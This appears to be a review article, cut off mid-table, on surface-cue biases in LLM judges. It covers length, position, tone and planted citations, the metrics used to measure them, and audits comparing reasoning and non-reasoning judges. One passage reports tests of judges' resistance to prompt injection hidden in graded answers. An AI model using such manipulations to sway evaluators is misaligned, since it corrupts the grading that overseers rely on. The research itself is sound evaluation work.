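# Surface-Cue Blind Spots in Language-Model Judges: What Scale and Reasoning Training Fix and What They Leave

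## Judge models, surface cues and how a blind spot is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. Researchers and companies use such judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because open-ended requests (write a travel blog post, explain inflation to a five-year-old) have no answer key for a simple program to check. The judge reads a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict. Surface cues are features unrelated to quality that can change the verdict, such as an answer's length, tidy formatting, a confident tone, or a citation of an expert who may not exist. A judge has a blind spot when it systematically mishandles one kind of cue or fault, and researchers disagree about which blind spots go away as judges improve.

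### What a judge does and who uses the verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formats that most later work follows. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, say out of ten. Either format can include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores miss small differences and can drift when the judge changes.

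Benchmarks and leaderboards use judges' verdicts to score models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates each of a model's 160 replies out of ten, and the model's score is the average. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Arena-Hard uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with answers from another version of GPT-4. Judges also serve as verifiers when a system samples several answers to one question and keeps the one the judge ranks highest.

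The third use is training. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard recipe. Developers copy a language model and train the copy on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. The result is a reward model, which returns a single number *r* for any answer. The chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

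so only the gap between the scores counts. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 2 means 88%. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original model towards answers with a higher *r*. If *r* rises with length whatever the content, training will pay for length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call these number-giving models discriminative judges, and call models that write out a verdict generative judges.

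### Early reports, 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues ran the first well-known length test in June 2023. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items above the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23) and GPT-4 on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three returned a tie when the two answers were identical, which suggests that the padding caused the failures. This is early evidence that a more capable judge is less swayed by length, but it rests on 23 answers and one way of padding, and newer models have long since replaced these judges.

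Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) then studied tone in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They paired an answer that followed the instruction with one that did not but often read better. On these adversarial pairs, judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than chance. GPT-4 reached 82.8% accuracy with the best prompt, while expert annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time across the whole benchmark. ChatGPT's low score is partly an artefact, because Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT-based judges screen the candidate pairs and discarded every pair that a majority of those verdicts got right.

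By 2024 other researchers treated the problem as a known nuisance. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue for opposite answers before a judge. They capped each transcript at 900 words to keep the judge's bias toward wordiness from affecting the results, and they ran every debate in both orders. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked for the point at which length starts to affect a judge's verdict. For a judge they had trained themselves, this happened when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

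Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, because the preferred answers in common preference sets come mostly from GPT-4, which writes at length. Their results only partly support this. A small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 23.5% of their length items right before any judge training and 76.5% after training on ordinary preference data.

### Bias and error

Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to separate judging bias from judging error. In their formulation, each answer has a task-related quality *Q*, meaning how well it does what the question asked, and irrelevant features *Z*, such as tone, length and layout. The context *C* is what surrounds the answers, such as the order in which they appear or a note that most people prefer the second. An ideal verdict depends on *Q* alone. Judging bias is a systematic shift in the verdict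 when *Z* or *C* changes and *Q* stays fixed. Judging error is a wrong verdict that comes from misreading *Q* because the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see the fault.

Their example is the question "What is the square root of 36?" One answer gives 6, because 6 times 6 is 36. The other gives 7, because 7 times 7 is 36. The answers are similar in length and shape, so style gives no reason to prefer the second. A judge that prefers it has missed that 7 times 7 is 49.

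On this basis, Zhou and colleagues classify as errors two behaviors that earlier work labeled biases. One is the "fallacy-oversight bias" of Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, where a judge ignores bad steps and looks only at the final result. The other is Park and colleagues' "familiar knowledge bias", where a judge prefers an answer that repeats a well-known idiom or fact to one that fits the instruction. The classification affects what to expect from better judges, because errors should shrink almost by definition as knowledge and reasoning improve, while the definition of bias does not imply that biases will.

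Wrong reasoning that sounds right fits neither category well. Turning a sound derivation into an unsound one changes *Q*, so a judge that accepts the result has not shown bias in Zhou and colleagues' sense. Ignorance may not be the cause either. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary maths problems it could solve when asked separately. They tested ten questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, though it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate call and adding that solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3.

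So GPT-4 mostly had the knowledge but was still swayed by the wrong text in front of it. This is an error by definition, but the mechanism looks much like bias. A practical way to tell whether a judge lacked the knowledge or was misled is to have it answer the question without seeing the candidate answer. A judge that fails this test lacked the knowledge, while one that succeeds but then passes the wrong answer was misled by something in how that answer was presented. The term "false acceptance" covers both cases, since it means only that a judge passed a wrong answer as correct.

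### Four measures and one worked example

The commonest experiment plants a cue. Researchers take a pair of answers, collect a verdict, add a surface cue (typically to the worse answer), and collect the verdict again. Studies report the outcome in several ways:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known right choice.
- The robustness rate, as Ye and colleagues define it, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue goes in. It needs no right answers, only two verdicts per pair.
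- The flip rate among verdicts that were right at first, which Zhou and colleagues call the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the number of verdicts that go from right to wrong divided by the number that were right to begin with.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance between two graders, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each hands out each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

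Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and gets 70 right. A cue added to the worse answers then changes 12 verdicts from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right.

| | Right with cue | Wrong with cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without cue | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong without cue | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. The robustness rate is 86%, because 58 verdicts stayed right and 28 stayed wrong. Of the 70 verdicts that were right at first, 12 (17%) became wrong. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs and the judge picks each position half the time, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, and kappa against the right choices drops from 0.40 to 0.20.

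The ten-point fall in accuracy is a net figure. On 100 items, a judge that lost 25 correct verdicts and gained 15 would show the same fall but be far more erratic than one that only lost 10.

The robustness rate counts the 28 verdicts that were wrong both with and without the cue as successes, and the 2 that the cue corrected as failures. If the cue had changed 7 verdicts from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, the rate would still be 86% and accuracy would have stayed at 70%. A judge that always picked the worse answer, with or without the cue, would score 100%. This is why Zhou and colleagues say that consistency, measured without known right answers, cannot separate a biased verdict from a mistaken one.

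The robustness rate also needs a baseline, because many judges change some of their verdicts when rerun on the same input. Ye and colleagues therefore ran each judgement a second time with nothing planted and called the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate. On their set of pairs from preference data, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict 85.6% of the time on a plain rerun and 84.6% of the time with a fake citation planted. The small difference suggests that the citation had almost no effect, whereas the 84.6% alone would suggest that it swayed about one verdict in seven.

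The flip rate of 17% leaves out the 30 pairs that the judge got wrong at the start. This makes judges hard to compare, since a judge with 90 right verdicts is tested on more pairs than a judge with 55, and the extra pairs are probably close calls, where a weak cue is enough to change the verdict. A better judge can look more fragile for that reason alone. Noise also causes flips, and a judge that tossed coins would lose half its right verdicts with no cue at all. Both problems can be addressed by counting flips in both directions, as Zhou and colleagues do, and applying McNemar's test, which checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. For 12 against 2 the statistic is (|12 − 2| − 1)² / 14 = 5.8, above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. For 7 against 7 it is close to zero. The flip rate is also imprecise with so few pairs, since a 95% interval around 12 out of 70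 runs from about 10% to 28%.

Kappa shows the damage more clearly than accuracy does, and it is less misleading when most answers fall in one class. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the key 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0 and it has accepted all ten wrong answers. Kappa is still misleading when the reference labels are biased. If the human graders also favor long answers, a judge with the same bias gets a high kappa.

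The choice of cases also changes the result. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn MT-Bench votes, slightly above the 81% agreement between humans. The 85% covers the 859 votes left after they removed ties. With ties and inconsistent verdicts kept in, agreement over 1,343 votes was 66%. If we use their random baselines of 50% and 33% as p_e, kappa is roughly 0.70 for the smaller set and 0.49 for the larger one.

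### The benchmarks

Six test sets recur in the literature on judges. Of these, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) focuses most on correctness. It sampled several answers per question from one strong model, GPT-4o, and kept the questions where some answers were right and some wrong. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, their writing style is roughly the same.

| Benchmark | Contents | What earns credit |
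|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with about 3,000 expert votes | Agreement with human votes |
| LLMBar (2023) | 419 pairs, 319 of them adversarial, where the worse answer often reads better | Choosing the answer that follows the instruction |
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 trios of prompt, better answer and worse answer, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, plus older preference sets | Scoring the better answer higher |
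| EvalBiasBench (2024) | 80 hand-checked pairs covering six kinds of misleading answer | Choosing the better answer, each order counted separately |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 350 pairs of one right and one subtly wrong answer in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | Choosing the right answer consistently across both orders |
| JudgeBiasBench (2026) | 4,504 pairs with planted cues of 12 kinds | A low flip rate among verdicts right at first |

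EvalBiasBench and JudgeBiasBench are different benchmarks from different groups. Some papers shorten the first name to "BiasBench", which makes them easier to confuse. EvalBiasBench is the test set from *OffsetBias*. Park and colleagues recommend it only as a supporting benchmark, because they picked or wrote the examples by hand and real models may seldom produce such deceptive answers. Its 80 pairs cover six kinds of bias, most with 12 to 14 pairs each.

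"Accuracy" also means different things from one set to the next. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 50% on EvalBiasBench, which counts each order separately, and 0% on JudgeBench, which marks contradictory verdicts as wrong. The sets overlap, too. Of the 456 items in RewardBench's hard-chat section, 419 come from LLMBar, so a judge that does well on one will do well on the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor built around new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

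### Four things that "a stronger judge" can mean

The first meaning of scale is more parameters. Park and colleagues tested two models from the Llama 3 family on EvalBiasBench, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 75.0% of items right, against 51.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score was 61.8% on length items, up from 23.5%, but on items where the bad answer invents content for an incomplete request, it was only 65.4%, up from 61.5%.

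Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 35.6% on the same set, less than half the score of its successor at the same size and well below the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Model generation mattered more than size in this comparison, but a new generation brings both new data and new tuning, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

The third meaning is reasoning training. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model such as DeepSeek-R1 to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and a reasoning-trained judge is a model of this kind used for grading. The fourth is more reasoning effort at run time, where a prompt or setting makes the model think longer without changing its weights.

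Early evidence on whether reasoning improves a judge is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' maths test, asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging cut its failures from 14 to 6. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%, with the same rules in both prompts. Reasoning may help most where there is something to calculate, but two small tests are not enough to establish that.

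Comparing a 2025 reasoning model with GPT-3.5 changes several of these factors at once, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the difference in results. A matched pair avoids most of this problem because its two models come from the same family and differ mainly in reasoning training, or in whether reasoning is switched on.

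## Audits of many judges on ordinary answers

In an audit, researchers run many judges on existing, unaltered answers and compare the verdicts with human labels or with each other. Audits are broader than matched-pair tests but less controlled. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report what they call the largest audit to date. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The oldest judge, Mixtral 8x22B, was released in April 2024 and the newest in March 2026. Every judge got the same pairwise prompt and ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least from run to run. They measured agreement with the labels on all three benchmarks, but the effects of length only on MT-Bench.

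### Agreement by generation and size

Newer judges did much better on JudgeBench, the test of correctness. Kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. For OpenAI's main models, it rose from 0.309 (GPT-4o, 2024) to 0.487 (GPT-4.1, 2025) and 0.606 (GPT-5.4, 2026). The same three models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, so their improvement was barely visible there. MT-Bench's labels are human votes, and voters often disagree.

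Norman and colleagues emphasize the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, which is 34 to 41 points for every judge. Most of this gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and judges reproduce ties badly. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. At that level of chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 needs agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 with ties kept in.

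Size had a less regular effect than generation. Five releases in the audit include a larger and a smaller model:

| Release | Larger model | Kappa on JudgeBench | Smaller model | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.309 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.325 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.466 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.578 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.782 |
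| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.372 |

On 350 items, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so the 2024 and 2025 rows show no difference by size, but the 2026 rows do. GPT-5.4-mini did no better than GPT-4.1-mini, which is eleven months older, so a recent release does not guarantee a good judge. Among open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (0.283) and Qwen 3 with 8 billion (0.289) had nearly equal kappas.

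These gains are mostly reductions in judging error, because a judge's style preferences have little effect on its choices in JudgeBench, where the answers in each pair match in style.

Nearly all the judges also worked without a long chain of thought. Norman and colleagues disabled or limited the built-in reasoning of seven models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, to keep the judges comparable. Their list of settings also shows limits on three other models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B) but none on MiniMax M2.7, which they name among the seven. The Claude models reason at length only on request. Longer thinking at run time therefore cannot explain the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, though reasoning training may have improved the weights in ways that last when reasoning is off. The bias figures for these models also describe a setting that many users would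 not choose. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three "thinking" judges would show little position bias, and two of them failed the test, but with their thinking disabled.

### Position, which needs no editing

Position is the only surface cue that an audit can test properly on unedited answers. Swapping two answers changes their order but not their text, so any change in the verdict beyond ordinary noise comes from the order.

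Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. This position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a split of about 69 to 31 between the positions. The ten newest or open "frontier" judges averaged 0.036 and the other eleven 0.062. Most of that difference comes from Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125), without which the other nine older judges average 0.040. In OpenAI's main line, the bias rose from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.083 for GPT-5.4 as accuracy improved.

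Position bias is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel. GPT-5.4-mini has a position bias of only 0.013, yet 13.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. For some judges, the share of changed verdicts also depended heavily on how hard the items were. It was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench for Llama 3.3 70B, and 12.7% and 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell slightly, from 3.8% to 2.2%. Order probably decides the verdict when the judge cannot tell which answer is right. If so, better knowledge removes much of the bias without any training against it.

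Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found a larger improvement between 2024 and 2026. They swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs, counted the verdicts that changed, and subtracted the number that changed on a rerun without the swap. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond that baseline. The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21. The prompt told every judge to ignore the order, but the older two failed to do so.

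### A length index close to zero

Length allows no such swap, because a longer answer is a different answer. Norman and colleagues used a correlation instead. For each pair, let *d* be the length of answer A minus the length of answer B, and let *v* be the verdict as a number, for instance 1 for A and −1 for B. The index is the Pearson correlation between the two:

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]

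If all length gaps were the same size and the longer answer came first half the time, r would equal 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the longer answer. So r would be 1 for a judge that always chose the longer answer and −1 for one that always chose the shorter.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest value of the 21 judges, 0.0103, which corresponds to the longer answer winning about 50.5% of the time. The lowest value was 0.0004 and the average was 0.0034. Norman and colleagues infer that judges have become much less sensitive to length since 2023, and they recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing this bias. They note that they used only one prompt and one measure, and they do not claim the bias is gone.

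The values are smaller than expected even if the judges ignored length. With 2,391 pairs and a true correlation of zero, sampling error alone would give the index a standard deviation of about 1/√2391, or 0.020. A judge that ignored length would therefore score further than 0.0103 from zero about 60% of the time, but none of the 21 did. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their sampling errors were partly shared, but probably not enough to explain this.

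The handling of the two orders could produce such a pattern. If a judge always prefers a 300-word answer to a 200-word one, then with the long answer first, the length difference is +100 and the verdict is A, coded as 1. With the long answer second, the difference is −100 and the verdict is B, coded as −1. Both cases correctly raise the correlation. But if the software computes the length difference only once, from the original order, and pairs it with the raw A or B verdict from both runs, the second case becomes +100 with −1 and cancels the first.

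Pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders would then drop out. Only the pairs where swapping the order changes the chosen answer, roughly one in ten on MT-Bench, would count, and the expected scatter would shrink to √(0.1/2391), or about 0.006, which is much closer to the reported values. Norman and colleagues do not explain how they coded the swapped verdicts, so this is a guess. They plan to release every verdict, and recomputing the index from those would show whether it is right.

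Another reason to doubt the audit's low correlations with length is that longer answers are often more complete, and people then prefer them for good reason. A judge that agrees with people should therefore show some correlation with length even if it has no bias. If the longer answer won 60% of the human votes on MT-Bench, for example, the human correlation would be about 0.2. A judge with a kappa of 0.45 against those votes, whose mistakes had nothing to do with length, would then have a correlation with length of about 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, nearly nine times the highest value in the audit.

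If the true correlation is near zero, either the people who voted on MT-Bench did not favor longer answers, or each judge penalizes length just enough to offset its link with quality. Judges do penalize length in some cases. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five 2026 judges turned against it too often. But it is hard to believe that 21 judges from nine providers would all strike the same balance. The audit does not include the same correlation for the human votes, which would help settle the question.

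### Judges compared with people

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, used human choices as the reference for length. They gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to "how" and "why" questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and tested three judges on part of a 5,074-pair sample. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each matched the human choice 68% to 69% of the time. They then counted the disagreements by direction:

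| Judge | People chose the shorter answer, judge the longer | People chose the longer answer, judge the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as GPT-4o's would occur less than once in a thousand times. Llama's split could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had length indexes below 0.004 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, so the two measures give conflicting results for the same models.

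If people mostly chose the shorter answers, even a judge that guessed at random would appear to lean towards longer ones in this table, and Jahan and colleagues do not report how often people did so. For Reddit and Stack Exchange, an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and overtook it in votes, which is a rough stand-in for quality. All three judges are also well behind current frontier models.

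Some audits have no human raters and can only compare judges with each other. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered MT-Bench's questions and then graded all the answers, including their own. Which model came first depended on the judge. The smallest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave every model an average between 7.87 and 8.02 out of ten and tied itself for first place, while the panel as a whole ranked it last. GPT-5.2 gave the same models averages from 6.09 to 8.67 and ranked itself first. Averaging over a panel removes such individual biases, and *CyclicJudge* gives an efficient way to do it. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, because that bias shifts the panel's average too.

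### Sixty pairs of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a shared leaning of this kind when it compared judges with human readers on fiction. Reasoning-trained models and their counterparts each wrote stories of about 500 words from the same 20 prompts. Twenty pairs matched a story by DeepSeek-R1 with one by DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model. Another forty matched stories by GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort, with stories by GPT-4o.

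Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote each story. For each pair, they chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional force and narrative complexity, and then overall.

The judges were five configurations of three models: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each rated stories one at a time from 1 to 5. For each quality, the researchers used the configuration that had best matched human ratings on an older set of 97 stories and counted the story with the higher average rating as the judges' choice.

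| Comparison | Human overall votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judges chose the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (default effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judges chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. On the five separate qualities, the gap between judges and readers was smaller, with the judges at 89.2% and the readers at 58.0%.

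Part of the contrast comes from the method. The human figure is a share of individual votes, while the judges' figure is a share of pairs after averaging, so a small but consistent difference in the judges' scores can decide nearly every pair. That difference averaged 0.41 points out of five, and only 0.21 for the DeepSeek stories. Two readers made the same choice 54% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and none of the overall human preferences in the table differs reliably from an even split.

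Even so, the judges often contradicted the readers, rather than simply seeing a difference that the readers missed. On the DeepSeek pairs, their overall choice matched the human majority only 30% of the time. All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 pairs. The judges chose the reasoning model in all three, but the readers preferred DeepSeek-V3's story in one.

Sentence length was the best candidate among the surface features that might explain the leaning. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the judges gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, most clearly on engagement (r = −0.70). Readers also tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.59 between the difference in sentence length and the share of votes. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost equal length, 10.6 and 10.7 words, and the judges still chose R1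 in 19 of 20 pairs.

Total length does not explain the preference either. The judges preferred R1's stories, which were 95 words longer than V3's, and GPT-5's, which were 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The researchers also tested whether the judges favored text similar to what they would write. They measured how predictable each story was to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judge models, and the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs.

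The preference for R1 therefore has no measured cause. The researchers suggest it may come from features such as polish or openly stated emotion. They did not measure these because no simple count captures them, and using a language model to rate them would bring back the problem under study. They also note that the Llama judges are older than most reasoning models, so they are unlikely to have learned the preference from such models' output. The result rests on 20 prompts and on judges that are not frontier models. Three of the five configurations use the same model, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. The result is good evidence that judges can share a strong preference even when they match human ratings on older stories, but weaker evidence of how common this is.

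### Length and quality, size and generation

Frontier judges can match experts closely and still give higher scores to longer answers. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 graded military planning briefs against checklists of 1,257 expert-written requirements. On a sample of 190 checklist verdicts, its kappa with the majority of four planners was 0.54, while the planners' average agreement with each other was 0.43. When models wrote without a length limit, the rank correlation between a brief's length and its score was 0.70. A cap of 3,000 words cut this to 0.26.

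The higher correlation need not be bias. Briefs earn checklist credit for what they cover, and 60% of the failures on required items were plain omissions, so a longer brief should score higher. A judge could also be lenient with long texts because they offer more passages that loosely fit a requirement. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, and adding more judges or unedited briefs would not distinguish them. That requires changing the length while holding the content fixed, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) did by expanding answers without adding facts.

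Size and generation are similarly hard to separate. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their closed models, so outsiders cannot tell how much size contributed to the doubling of kappa between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are from the same generation, but they may have been trained differently, so parameter count alone may not explain the wide gap between them.

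## Judges compared with and without reasoning training

Norman and colleagues' audit could not separate the effect of reasoning training from those of model size and newer data. A matched pair of judges comes closer to isolating that effect, because the two share an architecture, a size and most of their pretraining, but only one reasons at length.

### Two ways to build a matched pair

Some studies compare two released models that started from the same base, the best-known pair being DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Differences between the two judges reflect reasoning training, but also everything else the developers changed after pretraining, such as the instruction data and the rewards.

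Other studies use a hybrid model such as Qwen3, which has a setting that turns long thinking on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain a difference in verdicts. But the comparison can miss effects of reasoning training, because that training shaped the weights both modes share. If it made the model favor detailed answers, for example, the model might still favor them with thinking off.

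### Accuracy, instructions and injected commands

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairs of released models: DeepSeek-V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, and the Instruct versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-Next-80B with their Thinking versions. The study uses only open models because outsiders do not know how the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of closed models are related.

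The reasoning judge was more accurate on RewardBench in every pair, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. On JudgeBench, the three Qwen pairs gained 19.4, 9.9 and 3.0 points, but R1 scored 80.5% against V3's 84.2%. Huang and colleagues trace R1's lower score to knowledge questions and suggest, without having tested it, that its training made it more prone to invent facts.

Another test checked whether a judge applies the criterion it receives. It used pairs of human-rated answers in which answer A was better overall but answer B was better on one dimension, such as helpfulness. Each judge compared the answers twice, once overall and once on that dimension alone. Among the pairs where the judge chose A overall, the reversal rate is the share in which it switched to B when judging only that dimension. Reasoning raised this rate in all four pairs of judges. For example, it rose from 87.8% to 95.2% for DeepSeek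 and from 82.5% to 91.2% for Qwen3-Next. So the reasoning judges were better at ignoring an answer's other qualities when told to.

In three pairs, the reasoning judge was better on average at resisting prompt injection, where an answer contains text meant to manipulate the judge, but QwQ did slightly worse than Qwen2.5. These results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests.

### Two bias tests with opposite results

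Huang and colleagues tested for bias with EvalBiasBench and LLMBar. Reasoning lowered the score on EvalBiasBench in all four pairs and raised it on LLMBar in all four. They report percentages, which convert to counts because EvalBiasBench has 80 items and the LLMBar scores fit its 319 adversarial pairs (the two Qwen3-Next counts are approximate):

| Pair | EvalBiasBench, right out of 80 | LLMBar, right out of 319 |
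|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 65 → 52 (81.25% → 65.00%) | 244 → 252 (76.49% → 79.00%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 66 → 54 (82.50% → 67.50%) | 216 → 253 (67.71% → 79.31%) |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct → Thinking | 65 → 62 (81.25% → 77.50%) | 189 → 265 (59.25% → 83.07%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct → Thinking | 64 → 60 (80.00% → 75.00%) | about 206 → 247 (64.55% → 77.55%) |

With 80 items, each verdict is worth 1.25 points, so chance could account for a fall of several points. McNemar's test can settle some of this even though the paper gives only totals. R1 got 13 fewer items right than V3. If R1 corrected *g* of V3's mistakes, it must also have spoiled *g* + 13 of V3's right verdicts, and the test statistic is

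(13 − 1)² / (13 + 2g).

This statistic stays above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, as long as *g* is 12 or less. V3 made only 15 mistakes, so the fall would miss significance only if R1 corrected at least 13 of them and got at least 26 items wrong that V3 got right, which is very unlikely. QwQ lost 12 items net, and that fall is significant if QwQ corrected no more than 9 of Qwen2.5's 14 mistakes, which is likely.

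The two Qwen3 drops, by contrast, cannot be distinguished from chance. Even if Qwen3-30B's Thinking version had made three correct verdicts wrong and corrected none, the test statistic would be only 1.3, and the highest possible value for Qwen3-Next is 2.25. The fact that all four pairs moved in the same direction adds little evidence, because four coin tosses all agree one time in eight and the pairs share the same 80 items. A test set would need about 700 items to have a good chance of detecting a real drop of four points, assuming that the two judges disagreed on one item in seven.

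On LLMBar, the three Qwen gains are too large to be due to chance, whichever individual verdicts changed, but DeepSeek's gain of 8 items could be. R1 did worse than V3 on two of the four subsets, by 8 items and by 1, so it must have got at least 9 items wrong that V3 got right, and at least 17 right that V3 got wrong. That gives a test statistic of at most 1.9. RewardBench casts further doubt on the gain, because R1 scored 81.6% and V3 85.1% on its hard-chat section, which consists mostly of LLMBar items. Huang and colleagues mainly used each dataset's default prompt, so a change of prompt may have been enough to reverse the order of the two judges on largely the same items.

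Only the Qwen2.5 and QwQ pair clearly shows both a gain on LLMBar and a loss on EvalBiasBench. R1 was worse than V3 on EvalBiasBench and about level on LLMBar, while the two newer Qwen3 pairs improved greatly on LLMBar and may not have changed on EvalBiasBench.

Huang and colleagues almost certainly tested each item in only one order, because the EvalBiasBench scores all match whole numbers out of 80. Park and colleagues scored each order separately, which gives 160 trials. If the right answer came first more often than second, or the reverse, position bias could have raised or lowered a judge's score by a few items.

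### Where the lost items are

Huang and colleagues break down the EvalBiasBench scores by cue for the two pairs with clear falls. Converted to counts, they are:

| Type of misleading answer | Items | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer than the good answer | 17 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Concrete details, such as figures or cited authorities | 14 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
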